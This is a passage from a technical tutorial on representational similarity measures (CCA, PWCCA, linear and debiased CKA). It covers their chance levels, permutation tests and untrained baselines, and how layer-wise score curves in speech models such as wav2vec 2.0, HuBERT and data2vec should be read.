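|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA registered a change only after the layer had lost more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. PWCCA was worse than CKA at ignoring changes that do not matter. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models with different starting weights as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. That is a good reason to use CKA for matching layers across networks, but it matters less here because the feature matrix has no starting weights and stays the same at every layer.

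In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and adjusted it to maximise its similarity to electrode recordings from monkeys. On one set of recordings, CKA came close to 1, but a decoder still recovered less about the monkey's task from the adjusted noise than from the real recordings. The adjusted noise had matched the large components of the recordings but missed smaller ones that carried information about the task.

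They also derived how strongly CKA depends on variance. If noise of equal variance replaces component k in a copy of a dataset, the CKA between the copy and the original is roughly

(Σ λᵢ² − λₖ²) / Σ λᵢ².

In the layer with one large direction and nine small ones, replacing a small direction lowers the CKA score from 1 to 0.9999, and replacing the large one lowers it to 0.0009. The drop is quadratic in the replaced direction's variance because both matrices have the same uneven variances. With a one-column feature, the score depends linearly on the variance of the feature's direction. This weaker dependence can still hide a feature.

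The guarantee that a high CKA implies readability covers only a feature with one column, so their result doesn't contradict it. When Y has many columns, a few large ones can produce a high score by themselves. Cloos and colleagues also found no threshold for a good score that held across datasets. Procrustes scores above 0.5 sufficed for one set of recordings, while another required more than 0.8.

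### Outliers, shifted groups and copied units

A layer can also acquire a large direction that has little to do with the feature. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a layer with a copy in which they had moved some of the examples a distance c in one direction. They proved that as c grows, linear CKA approaches a limit that can be close to zero. If a single example ends up far from the rest, the limit is

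(1 / (n − 1)) × (‖x‖² / mean ‖x‖²) × √PR,

where x is that example's original activations and the mean is over all examples. For an example of typical size among 10,000, in a layer with a participation ratio of 100, this is about 0.001. The two sets of activations are identical except for one row.

By the same reasoning, linear CKA for a one-column feature approaches r² as the shift grows, where r is the correlation between the feature and membership of the moved group. This is because the layer's variance then comes almost entirely from the difference between the moved examples and the others. With one outlier among 1,000 examples, r² is typically about 0.001, so even a perfectly readable feature would have a flat, low curve at the affected layers. If the group matches the feature, as when all the high-pitched recordings shift together, the score rises towards 1.

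CCA need not fall in these cases, because regression can give the shifted direction a weight of zero. It does fall if only that direction carries the feature. Davari and colleagues note that the shift similarly has no effect on the network's next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to it. They also proved that the shift can lower CKA while the same boundary still separates two groups of examples with the same margin. In addition, they trained networks to produce high or low CKA values with little change in the networks' behaviour.

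Using an RBF kernel does not reliably fix this. Davari and colleagues saw many of the same problems with it, and when Islam and colleagues moved two clusters of points apart, RBF CKA fell even with a smaller bandwidth. It is more useful to check the data by listing the examples with the largest activations at each layer, removing the most extreme 1%, and seeing whether the curve changes.

Copied units have a similar effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero, and that duplicating units is enough to cause this. Suppose one unit tracks the feature and 99 identical units track something unrelated, all with equal variance. The identical units form a single direction with 99 times the variance, so linear CKA for the feature is 1/√(1 + 99²) ≈ 0.01, while CCA is still 1.

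### The scores as linear readouts

Harvey and colleagues showed that CCA and linear CKA are both measures of linear decoding, with different penalties. Suppose a decoder has to produce a target z from the layer with weights w. It chooses the w that maximises

zᵀXw/n − ½ wᵀGw,

where the matrix G defines the penalty. If G is the identity matrix (or a multiple of it), the penalty is on large weights. If G is the layer's covariance matrix, the penalty is on a large output. The paper fits one decoder to X and another to Y for the same target, measures how well their outputs agree, and averages over random targets. After normalisation, the penalty on weights gives linear CKA and the penalty on output gives the mean squared canonical correlation.

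When Y has only one column, the average is over a single target, the feature itself. CCA then corresponds to ordinary regression, and CKA to a cruder decoder that weights each unit by its covariance with the feature and ignores correlations between units. CKA gives a lower score to a feature encoded in a low-variance direction because reading it from there takes large weights.

Ridge regression lies between CCA and CKA, with G equal to the covariance matrix plus κ times the identity. Before normalisation, a feature exactly along a direction of variance λ scores λ/(λ + κ). In the layer with variances of 100 and 1, κ = 1 gives 0.99 for the high-variance direction and 0.5 for a low-variance one. Ridge suits a researcher who believes that directions with very low variance are mostly noise but doesn't want to discard them.

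Later work interprets these scores more cautiously. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, treat CKA and Procrustes as estimates of the information usable by a restricted set of predictors, which differs between the two scores. Two sets of activations can look different under a rigid set of predictors and identical under a more flexible one, so a low score is always relative to the set of predictors. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) accepts the link between CKA and average decoding but warns against using CKA as a direct proxy for linear separability, and uses it only to describe a layer's overall geometry. This caution seems right for feature matrices with many columns, since an average over random targets reveals little about any one target.

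### Six speech models compared

Most tests of these scores compare networks with each other. Pasad's thesis is more relevant here because it compares layers with external features: phone labels, word labels and attributes of word meaning. It covers the smaller (Base) and larger versions of three speech models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec. It uses the CCA variants, linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, as well as two tools designed for labels. One is a linear classifier, and the other clusters the activations and computes the mutual information between clusters and labels.

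The tools' results differed most for phones in data2vec-Base. CKA, Procrustes and mutual information all peaked at layer 4 and then fell steadily, while the CCA variants that average several correlations showed two peaks. The classifier's curve was more like those of the CCA variants and stayed high through the middle and late layers. A researcher who had used only CKA would have concluded that the network encodes phones at layer 4 and then loses them, although the classifier could still identify them in much later layers.

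Pasad attributes the differences to the tools' different objectives, but the formulas suggest a more specific explanation. CKA and Procrustes weight directions by variance. Clustering does too, in effect, because high-variance directions dominate the distances between activations that it relies on. CCA and an unpenalised linear classifier can rescale any direction. This would explain the split if phones stayed readable in the later layers but accounted for less of the variance there. Computing V at each layer would test this explanation.

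The tools agreed in some cases. All of them gave similar curves for words in wav2vec 2.0 Base, and all except Procrustes did for meaning in the larger HuBERT. Procrustes failed on meaning in all six models, with scores close to zero at every layer. Some scores were slightly negative, which is mathematically impossible and so points to numerical error.

CKA scores never rose above 0.4 for phones and words or 0.2 for meaning. A layer can score this low even when the features are easy to read from it. For example, labels for 39 equally common phones have equal variance along 38 directions after centring. If a layer had equal variance along 240 directions, and 38 of them separated the phones perfectly, its linear CKA would be √(38/240) ≈ 0.40 and its CCA would be 1.

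The CCA variants agreed with one another, except for the first canonical correlation, which one-hot labels inflate. For the attributes of meaning, which are not one-hot, the first correlation followed the same trend as the other variants. SVCCA gave similar curves with thresholds from 50% to 99%, so discarding the low-variance directions did not remove the feature here.

Pasad also trained models on single layers for four tasks, including phone recognition and speech recognition, to see which scores predicted a layer's usefulness. PWCCA and the linear classifier tracked performance better than CKA and mutual information did. Layers that performed about equally well had widely different CKA scores, as one would expect if CKA depends partly on variance that a trained readout can ignore. PWCCA's phone scores predicted performance less well than its word scores, mainly because of the data2vec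 models. Pasad recommends PWCCA overall, or mean CCA, because neither needs the extra settings of the other CCA variants.

CKA and PWCCA are quick enough to compute that you can use both. For phone labels at one layer, a single run on an ordinary processor took 0.3 seconds for CKA, 1.4 seconds for PWCCA and 10.9 seconds for the linear classifier.

### Which score to use

| Question | Score | Main precaution |
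|---|---|---|
| Can a weighted sum of units recover this one-column feature? | CCA, which equals R | Fit and score on different examples |
| How much of a many-column feature can weighted sums recover? | Mean CCA, or PWCCA with standardised columns | Plot R for each column as well |
| Is the feature prominent in the layer's overall geometry? | Linear CKA | Report V and PR, and check for outliers |
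| Is the relation curved? | RBF CKA | Try several bandwidths |

The usual purpose is to find the layer where a feature is most readable. For this, CCA or ridge regression should be the main score, and linear CKA should supplement it. If CCA and CKA peak at the same layer, the feature is both readable and prominent there. If CCA is high and CKA is low, the feature probably lies on low-variance directions or in a layer whose variance is spread over many directions. V and PR can distinguish these two cases.

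If a published study reports only a low CKA curve, you can't recover R from it. To tell whether the feature is readable, you have to score the activations again with CCA or a linear probe.

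## Working out the score that chance alone would give

A CCA score of 0.8 can be good evidence that a layer encodes a feature, or it can be no higher than random numbers would give. The chance level depends on the number of examples, the number of columns in X and Y, and how the variance is spread over those columns. The last two usually change from layer to layer, so the chance level changes too, and the scores for an unrelated feature can rise with depth. A researcher therefore needs the chance level for every layer before interpreting a peak.

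### Why CCA gives every feature a perfect score in a wide layer

Suppose the centred activation matrix X has n rows and rank n − 1, meaning that n − 1 of its columns are independent. Every canonical correlation is then 1, whatever the feature:

1. Centring makes the entries of each column add up to zero. The columns of length n with this property form a space of n − 1 dimensions.
2. The columns of X lie in this space and n − 1 of them are independent, so their weighted sums fill the whole space.
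3. A centred feature column y lies in the same space. Some set of weights a therefore gives Xa = y exactly, which is a correlation of 1.
4. The same argument applies to any weighted sum of Y's columns, so all the canonical correlations are 1.

For example, suppose one unit outputs 1, 0, −1 on three inputs and another outputs 1, −2, 1. A feature with the values 5, −1, −4 equals 4.5 times the first unit plus 0.5 times the second. Any other three numbers that add up to zero can also be written as a weighted sum of the two units.

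*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves more generally that any score unaffected by invertible linear changes to a layer gives the same value for all layers with at least as many independent columns as examples. Switching to another score of this kind therefore doesn't help. The flattened ResNet-50 block described earlier has 200,704 columns and could fit any feature perfectly on a sample of 200,000 photographs.

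Some correlations reach 1 even sooner. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023) point out in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis* that this happens once the columns of X and Y together outnumber the examples, because two large subspaces of a small space must overlap. With 150 examples, 100 layer dimensions and 60 feature columns, at least 100 + 60 − 149 = 11 of the correlations are exactly 1.

A score can be below 1 even when the sample is too small, because software handles the saturated case in different ways. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) scored pairs of unrelated random matrices of equal width. Mean CCA was highest when the width was close to the number of examples and fell at larger widths, while PWCCA stayed near its maximum.

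### Chance values of CCA in narrower layers

A one-column feature unrelated to the layer points in a random direction in the space of n − 1 dimensions. If the layer has p independent columns, they span p of those dimensions and on average capture a share p/(n − 1) of the feature's variance. That share is R², and the CCA score is its square root, so chance alone gives a score of about √(p/(n − 1)). With 150 examples and 50 independent columns, this is √(50/149) ≈ 0.58.

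A feature matrix with several columns gives several correlations, and the largest can be much higher. Wachter worked out in 1980 how the correlations spread when the data are unrelated. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors*, state the result for normally distributed data with p and q columns, where p + q is less than n. In large samples, the largest correlation approaches

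√(c₁(1 − c₂)) + √(c₂(1 − c₁)), with c₁ = p/n and c₂ = q/n.

For 150 examples, 50 layer dimensions and 17 features, c₁ is 0.333 and c₂ is 0.113, which gives 0.54 + 0.27 ≈ 0.82. In a sample this small, the largest correlation is usually slightly below that value. Subtracting the two roots instead of adding them gives the lower end of the range, so even the smallest of the 17 correlations is about 0.27. With 10,000 examples, the largest correlation is about 0.11.

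Bao and colleagues also worked out what happens when one true correlation, with square r, is nonzero and the rest are zero. If r is below √(c₁c₂/((1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))), the largest measured correlation approaches the same value as for unrelated data, so it can't be used to detect the true correlation. If r is above that threshold, the square of the largest measured correlation approaches r(1 − c₁ + c₁/r)(1 − c₂ + c₂/r), which is always higher than r. The table applies these formulas to 50 layer dimensions and 17 features.

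| Examples | Examples per column of X and Y | One-column feature, by chance | Largest of 17 correlations, by chance | Weakest true correlation that stands out | Measured value of a true 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 670 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 3,350 | 50 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 149 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

With 150 examples, a feature that truly correlates at 0.7 with some weighted sum of units scores only 0.04 more than an unrelated one. CCA also estimates the weights poorly. Bykhovskaya and Gorin's formula for the estimation error gives a correlation of only about 0.79 between the weighted sum that CCA picks in this case and the right one. This matters if the researcher later uses those weights to find the feature's direction in the layer.

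Most rules of thumb for the number of examples come from brain research, where participants are few and measurements are many. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* (Helmer, Warrington and colleagues, 2024) examines the instability of CCA in such data. *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* gives 10 participants per feature as the recommended minimum and mentions stricter thresholds of 42 and 50. *Multivariate analytical approaches for investigating brain-behavior relationships* cites work suggesting that stable estimates need at least 50. The feature count in these rules includes the columns on both sides. In the table, 10 examples per column still leaves a chance correlation of 0.42, so 50 seems the better target. The rules also assume that examples are independent, and positions from the same photograph are not.

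### Chance values of linear CKA

Linear CKA doesn't reach 1 as abruptly as CCA, but it also has a chance level above zero. Take unrelated, independent columns that all have variance 1, with p₁ of them in X and p₂ in Y. The formula is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), and each part has a simple approximate size:

- Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products that average zero, so its expected square is about n. There are p₁p₂ entries, which makes ‖YᵀX‖² about n·p₁·p₂.
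- XᵀX has p₁ diagonal entries of about n, which contribute p₁n² to its squared size. Its other entries, roughly p₁² of them, have an expected square of about n each. ‖XᵀX‖ is therefore about √(n·p₁(p₁ + n)).
- In the same way, ‖YᵀY‖ is about √(n·p₂(p₂ + n)).

Dividing gives

chance CKA ≈ √(p₁p₂ / ((p₁ + n)(p₂ + n))).

With 150 examples, a layer of 2,048 units and a feature matrix of 100 columns, the score expected from chance alone is 0.61. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.04. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an almost identical formula, with n + 1 in place of n.

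Real layers usually have a lower chance level than this because a few directions account for most of their variance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all ways of shuffling the examples:

chance CKA = √(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1).

PR is the participation ratio from the previous section, computed on the sample. If a layer of 2,048 units has a participation ratio of 10 and the feature matrix has a ratio of 5, the chance level with 150 examples is √50/149 ≈ 0.05, not 0.61. The formula also holds for RBF CKA, with the participation ratio computed from the centred similarity table. A very small bandwidth pushes that ratio towards n − 1, which raises the chance level.

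A change in participation ratio with depth can alone produce a trend in the scores for an unrelated feature. With 150 examples and a feature matrix whose ratio is 9, three layers with ratios of 4, 25 and 100 have chance levels of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.20. A reader who saw only these scores might conclude that the network builds up the feature layer by layer.

Murphy and colleagues found such a trend in real data. They compared the layers of two image networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same pictures. Linear CKA rose with depth for both kinds of recording, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and magnetoencephalography (MEG). It also rose after they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to a different picture. The real pairing scored slightly higher than the shuffled one for fMRI and no higher for MEG.

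### Removing the bias from CKA

The bias comes from the diagonals of the two similarity tables. Each diagonal entry is the similarity of an example to itself, which is never negative. The two diagonals therefore agree to some extent even when the feature has nothing to do with the layer. The debiased estimator sets both diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. If K and L are the tables with zero diagonals, S(K) is the sum of all entries of K, and S(KL) is the sum of all entries of the matrix product KL, it computes

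H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + S(K)S(L)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S(KL)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). It can be slightly negative.

Shi and colleagues prove that its average over all shuffles is exactly 0 and its standard deviation is √(2/(n(n − 3))), whatever the participation ratios. For 150 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.01. The next table uses 150 examples to compare a perfectly readable one-column feature with an unrelated one in the three layers from the previous section, which have 4, 25 and 100 directions of equal variance.

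| Directions in the layer | Linear CKA, readable feature | Linear CKA, unrelated feature | Debiased CKA, readable feature | Debiased CKA, unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the widest layer, the ordinary scores of 0.10 and 0.07 are hard to tell apart. The debiased score of 0.06 is smaller but about six standard deviations above chance. Debiasing does not remove the decline from 0.49 to 0.06, because that decline comes from CKA's weighting by variance rather than from chance.

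In Murphy and colleagues' data, debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled recordings and positive for some of the correctly paired fMRI data. Debiasing was also needed to reproduce the finding from previous studies that early visual areas match the network's early layers best. All the debiased values were small.

The estimator assumes that the researcher has recorded every unit of interest. If X contains only a sample of a layer's units, that also distorts CKA. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), Chun, Canatar and colleagues propose an estimator that corrects for the sampling of both inputs and units. They developed it mainly for brain recordings, which capture few of the neurons in an area.

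### Scoring on held-out examples

CCA has a high chance level because it chooses its weights to fit the same examples that it is scored on. Scoring the weights on new examples removes the advantage. A full procedure looks like this:

1. Split the inputs into training, validation and test sets. Keep all rows from the same photograph, recording or person in the same set.
2. For each layer, fit the weights on the training set.
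3. Apply those weights to the validation set, compute the correlations there, and pick the layer with the highest score.
4. Report that layer's score on the test set.

The separate test set matters because the highest of many noisy scores is probably too high, even if each one is unbiased. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) follows this plan, using ridge regression to test for 63 hand-computed features of electrical brain activity in three networks on five medical tasks. No patient appears in more than one set. To count as encoded, a feature must also score higher than two controls by a margin fixed in advance: the same feature with its values shuffled, and random numbers. By this standard, the networks encoded the feature in 847 of the 945 combinations of feature, network and task.

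*Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* repeated a published analysis that linked brain connectivity to symptoms of depression, with about 1.3 participants per variable. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.98, but they fell to about 0 on held-out participants, and neither was significant in a permutation test.

Part of the inflation came from an earlier step, which selected the 150 connectivity measures, out of about 30,000, that correlated best with the same participants' symptoms. A researcher who keeps only the units that correlate with pitch, and then runs CCA against pitch, makes the same mistake. Any selection that uses the feature has to be done on the training set alone.

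The held-out correlation for an unrelated feature averages zero but varies by about 1/√m, where m is the number of held-out examples. That is 0.18 for 30 examples and 0.04 for 700. Taking absolute values would bring back a positive chance level, so each correlation should keep its sign. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the held-out set, makes better use of a small sample.

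Held-out scores can also be too low. With few training examples, the fitted weights are noisy and score lower than the best weights would. A low held-out score from 150 examples is therefore weak evidence that the feature is unreadable. To check whether the sample is too small, one can fit the weights on a quarter, half and all of the training set. If the held-out score is still rising, more examples would raise it further.

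### Reducing the number of dimensions

The other way to lower the chance level of CCA is to reduce p. With 150 examples and a one-column feature, going from 50 dimensions to 10 lowers it from 0.58 to 0.26.

1. Choose a number of dimensions k well below n, ideally n/50 or less.
2. At every layer, keep the first k principal components of X. Choose them without looking at Y.
3. Score the reduced layers, and repeat with a few other values of k.

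Keeping the same number of dimensions, k, in every layer gives all layers about the same chance level. Keeping a fixed share of the variance, as SVCCA usually does, can leave 10 dimensions in one layer and 200 in another, so the score curve partly reflects how many dimensions were kept. Morcos and colleagues handled a similar problem, comparing networks of different widths, by using a random subset of 128 filters from each.

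However, discarding components may remove a feature that lies on a low-variance direction. If the score at one layer keeps rising on held-out data as k grows, the feature probably lies partly on the smaller components. Ridge regression is often better in that case.

### A permutation test for the whole curve

The formulas above assume independent examples, and some also assume normally distributed data. A permutation test works for any score, without a formula or a particular distribution. Shuffling the rows of Y pairs each input's activations with the feature value of another input. This destroys any relation between the two matrices but keeps the same values in each column.

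Testing each layer separately isn't enough. With 12 layers and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 5%. The solution is to apply the search for the highest layer to the shuffled data too:

1. Score every layer against Y and record the highest score, M.
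2. Shuffle the rows of Y once. Leave X alone.
3. Score every layer against this shuffled Y and record the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 999 times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffles whose highest score is at least M) / 1,000.

If p is below 0.05, a maximum as high as M would be rare for an unrelated feature, even after searching all the layers. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so the test doesn't overcorrect for the search. If the original analysis selected units, fitted weights or tuned a penalty, each shuffle has to repeat those steps. The test takes fairly little compute for CCA because the matrix Q_X stays the same in every shuffle. Averaging each layer's shuffled scores also gives a chance curve to plot beneath the real one.

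Gröger and colleagues describe this procedure for comparing two networks and test it on random data. The highest raw CKA score was larger for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two, even though the networks being compared were unrelated. Correcting each layer's score separately and then taking the highest did not remove this inflation, but applying the test to the maximum did.

Using the maximum causes a different problem if the layers have different chance levels. Of the three layers with chance levels of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.20, the first might score 0.15, nearly four times its chance level. The highest shuffled score will usually come from the third layer and be around 0.20, so the test would miss a real relation in the first layer.

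Shi and colleagues argue that this happened in the main result of Gröger and colleagues, who had reported that larger language models resemble image models more closely under CKA, but that this trend mostly disappears after calibration. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For one family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that calibrating the maximum changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign. They object to comparing calibrated maxima across models. The p-value remains valid, but the test can be insensitive to layers with a low chance level.

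For a score curve, the layers should be on a common scale before you take the maximum. To do this, you subtract the layer's average shuffled score from each score, divide by the standard deviation of that layer's shuffled scores, and use the results in steps 1 and 3. Debiased CKA has nearly the same effect, because its average and standard deviation under shuffling are the same at every layer.

Shuffling single rows is valid only if the rows are interchangeable. Suppose X has a row for every 20 milliseconds of speech and the feature is the speaker's average pitch. Rows from the same recording share both a pitch value and a voice, so shuffling them one by one makes the chance level too low. For such data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, which here means swapping pitch values between whole recordings.

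Shuffling the real feature is also better than replacing it with random numbers. Random columns spread their variance more evenly than most real features do, so they have a higher participation ratio and a higher chance level in linear CKA. A researcher who used them could dismiss a real relation as chance.

### An untrained network as a second baseline

Passing the permutation test shows that a layer has some relation to the feature. Even a network with random weights will often pass, because its activations and the feature are both computed from the same input. To find out what training contributed, the researcher needs to compare the trained network's score curve with that of the same architecture before training.

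The toy network from the first section shows why. We can replace the weights of 1 and −1 in its second layer with random ones. If the two new weights have opposite signs, which happens half the time, the CCA score for m² at layer 2 is 0.96, the same as in the trained network. If they have the same sign, it is 0.45. The first layer still scores 0, so the curve always rises at layer 2, regardless of training.

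Convolutional layers can produce such trends on a larger scale. In a speech network, each convolution combines neighbouring time steps, so frames in deeper layers cover more of the audio, until one frame spans about as much time as one column of a spectrogram. The match with the spectrogram can therefore improve with depth simply because the time windows become more alike. The close match in the untrained music networks described earlier shows how high this baseline can be.

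You can build this baseline by creating the network several times with different random weights, using the trained network's initialisation method, then recording the same layers on the same inputs and scoring them against the same Y. You can then plot the average and range of the untrained curves alongside the trained curve. Both the trained and untrained curves need held-out CCA or debiased CKA, because training also changes a layer's participation ratio and therefore the chance level of ordinary CKA.

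If the trained curve is higher than the untrained ones at a layer, training made the feature more readable or more prominent there. If the curves coincide, the architecture and the inputs are enough to explain the peak. The feature is still readable at that layer, but the peak isn't evidence that the network learned to extract it. A trained curve below the untrained ones suggests training made the feature harder to read or reduced its share of the variance, which can happen when the task doesn't require the feature.

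## Reading the curve: single peaks, double peaks and plateaus

Even when a score curve is above both chance and an untrained baseline, its shape still needs explaining. Speech models provide the best evidence, because researchers have scored many networks of similar design against the same phone and word labels. Four of these networks, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec, pass audio through seven convolutional layers and then 12 or 24 transformer layers. All four learn from unlabelled speech by predicting something about masked stretches of audio. They differ mainly in what they predict, called the training target.

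### How the training target shapes the curve

| Model | Training target for a hidden stretch | Phone and word scores |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | Features from its own convolutional layers, to be picked out from wrong candidates | Peak in the middle layers and fall sharply at the top |
| HuBERT, WavLM | A cluster label derived from a middle transformer layer of an earlier model | Phones stay highest near the end, and words peak later than in wav2vec 2.0 |
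| data2vec | The average of its own upper layers when nothing is hidden | Two peaks |

The target of wav2vec 2.0 describes about 25 milliseconds of sound. To predict it, the network has to use the surrounding speech, where information about phones and words helps, and then produce something that resembles local sound again. Pasad and colleagues saw this when they compared each transformer layer with the transformer's input. The similarity fell in the middle layers and rose again towards the end, while in an untrained network the layers barely changed. The phone and word curves roughly mirror this, rising in the middle layers and falling towards the end. Their fall therefore reflects, at least in part, a conversion into the format that the target requires.

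*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) computed its cluster labels before training. In the published model these labels come from a middle layer of an earlier HuBERT, and Pasad suggests they resemble phones. If so, the last layers have to predict something phone-like, and phones stay readable there. WavLM uses HuBERT's clusters and has a similar phone curve.

In *data2vec*, Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2022) formed the smaller speech model's training target by averaging the top eight of 12 transformer layers (layers 5 to 12). Pasad found that the first peak coincides with the shallowest layer in the target and that the second lies near the deepest. The word peaks come a couple of layers after the phone peaks. This match suggests that the target layers determine where the peaks fall, but that explanation is untested. If it is right, a model trained on the average of only the top four layers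 should have its first peak near layer 9. The second phone peak also depends on the score, since it does not appear in CKA.

Models trained with other kinds of data fit the same explanation. Whisper learns to transcribe speech into pieces of words, and its word scores rise up to the last encoder layer, while its phone scores peak earlier. VG-HuBERT starts from HuBERT and learns to match speech with images, a task for which individual phones may matter little. Its phone scores drop sharply in the last layers.

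### Evidence from retraining

Published models differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference moved the peak. To find out, in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) trained two versions of HuBERT. One used its usual loss (the error that training reduces) and the other used the loss from wav2vec 2.0. They trained both in two rounds. In the first round, the targets were clusters of simple acoustic measurements. In the second, they were clusters of activations from layer 6 of the first-round HuBERT.

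The training round affected the curves much more than the form of the loss did. In first-round models, word scores peaked at about 0.6 at layers 6 and 7, then fell almost to their initial level. In second-round models, they peaked at about 0.66 at layer 9 and fell much less. Phone scores dropped sharply after layer 9 only in the first round. The curves of a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as both rounds together still had the first-round shape, so extra training alone doesn't explain the change.

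The second round also used 500 clusters instead of 100, which could explain some of the difference. A third round with 500 clusters raised the word peak again, so the source of the targets probably matters too. Huo and Dunbar tested only the smaller models.

A double peak can also come from a second loss. MR-HuBERT, a variant of HuBERT, processes speech at a coarser time step in its middle layers and has a second loss there. Its word curve has one peak near the middle and another near the end. *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions* compared published versions of the model that each lacked one component. The middle peak disappeared in the version without the second loss, but the curve stayed the same in the version without the coarser time step.

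Subtle changes to the targets can affect the height of a curve. In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used targets that give each moment of speech a probability for each of 100 clusters. For a control, they kept the most likely cluster and its probability but shuffled the other values among the remaining clusters. In three training runs, a linear classifier identified phones more accurately from the model with the original targets, by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points. These gains are small and uneven, but they are in identifying phones, which were not part of the targets.

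Architecture seems to matter less than the target in these models. *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025) scored HuBERT-style models built from Mamba layers instead of transformer layers. These models' phone scores also rose with depth and peaked at or near the last layer.

Where a peak falls therefore depends partly on what the layers above it were trained to produce. A peak for phones at layer 6 of one network is weak evidence of where phones will peak in a network with a different target.

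### Different features in the same network

In *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection*, Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026) used PWCCA to study which acoustic features of real and fake speech WavLM's layers encode. For each utterance and layer, they took the mean and standard deviation of each of the 768 units over time and reduced the resulting 1,536 numbers to 50 principal components. They compared the layers with 17 acoustic features, using up to 5,000 utterances for each group of faking methods. Using 50 dimensions at every layer keeps the score expected by chance about equal across layers.

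Scores for most of the features peaked around layer 7 of 12. The spectral centroid, which measures how bright a voice sounds, reached 0.96 there, while the formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) peaked at only 0.70 to 0.78. Scores for three measures of voice quality rose all the way to layer 12: jitter (irregularity in the pitch period) from 0.52 to 0.89, shimmer (irregularity in loudness) from 0.53 to 0.90, and the ratio of harmonic sound to noise from 0.55 to 0.94.

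These opposite trends may have a simpler explanation. Each score is the squared correlation between a feature and the layer's first canonical variate, which is the first weighted sum of units that CCA finds. If CCA found that sum using all 17 features together, every score at a layer refers to the same direction. The centroid and another spectral feature, which scored 0.96 and 0.92 at layer 7, would then have to correlate with each other at 0.88 or more. With depth, the first variate could shift from spectral features towards voice quality while both remained equally readable along other directions. Regressing each feature separately on the 50 components would test this.

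Mallat and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each layer to detect fake speech. Layer 11 had the lowest error rate, 6.07%. The voice-quality scores peaked at layer 12, where the error rate was 7.3%, so the layer with the peak was not the best one for detecting fake speech.

Pasad found that WavLM matches the spectrogram closely at its last convolutional or first transformer layers, well before layer 7. The two results don't conflict, because Pasad used one row per short frame and Mallat and colleagues used one per utterance. A description of where a feature peaks should therefore include the time scale.

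Nguyen and colleagues studied a network that rates how intelligible people are after treatment for cancer of the mouth or throat. They fine-tuned the larger wav2vec 2.0 model to transcribe speech, then trained it on expert ratings of French recordings from 87 patients and 40 healthy speakers. They used PWCCA to score its 24 layers frame by frame against 25 acoustic measurements.

The first mel-frequency cepstral coefficient (MFCC 1), which roughly describes the balance between low and high frequencies, had the highest correlation across the layers and ranked near the top throughout. The next three coefficients ranked high in the early layers, then fell relative to pitch and formant energy. A feature can rise in rank simply because other features' scores have fallen, so the scores are a better guide than the ranks.

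Scores for the 25 measurements generally fell at the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this layer may hold higher-level information about speech that the measurements don't capture. That would also fit the other speech models, whose last layers adapt to whatever the training requires. Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that the network relies more on spectral features, pitch and loudness than on voice quality, but correlations can't show which features the network uses.

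### Plateaus

Many curves have no clear peak because neighbouring layers score almost the same. One common reason is the residual connection, a shortcut that adds a block's input to its output:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + f(hₗ),

where hₗ is the input to block l and f is what the block computes. If f(hₗ) is small compared with hₗ, the next layer is mostly a copy.

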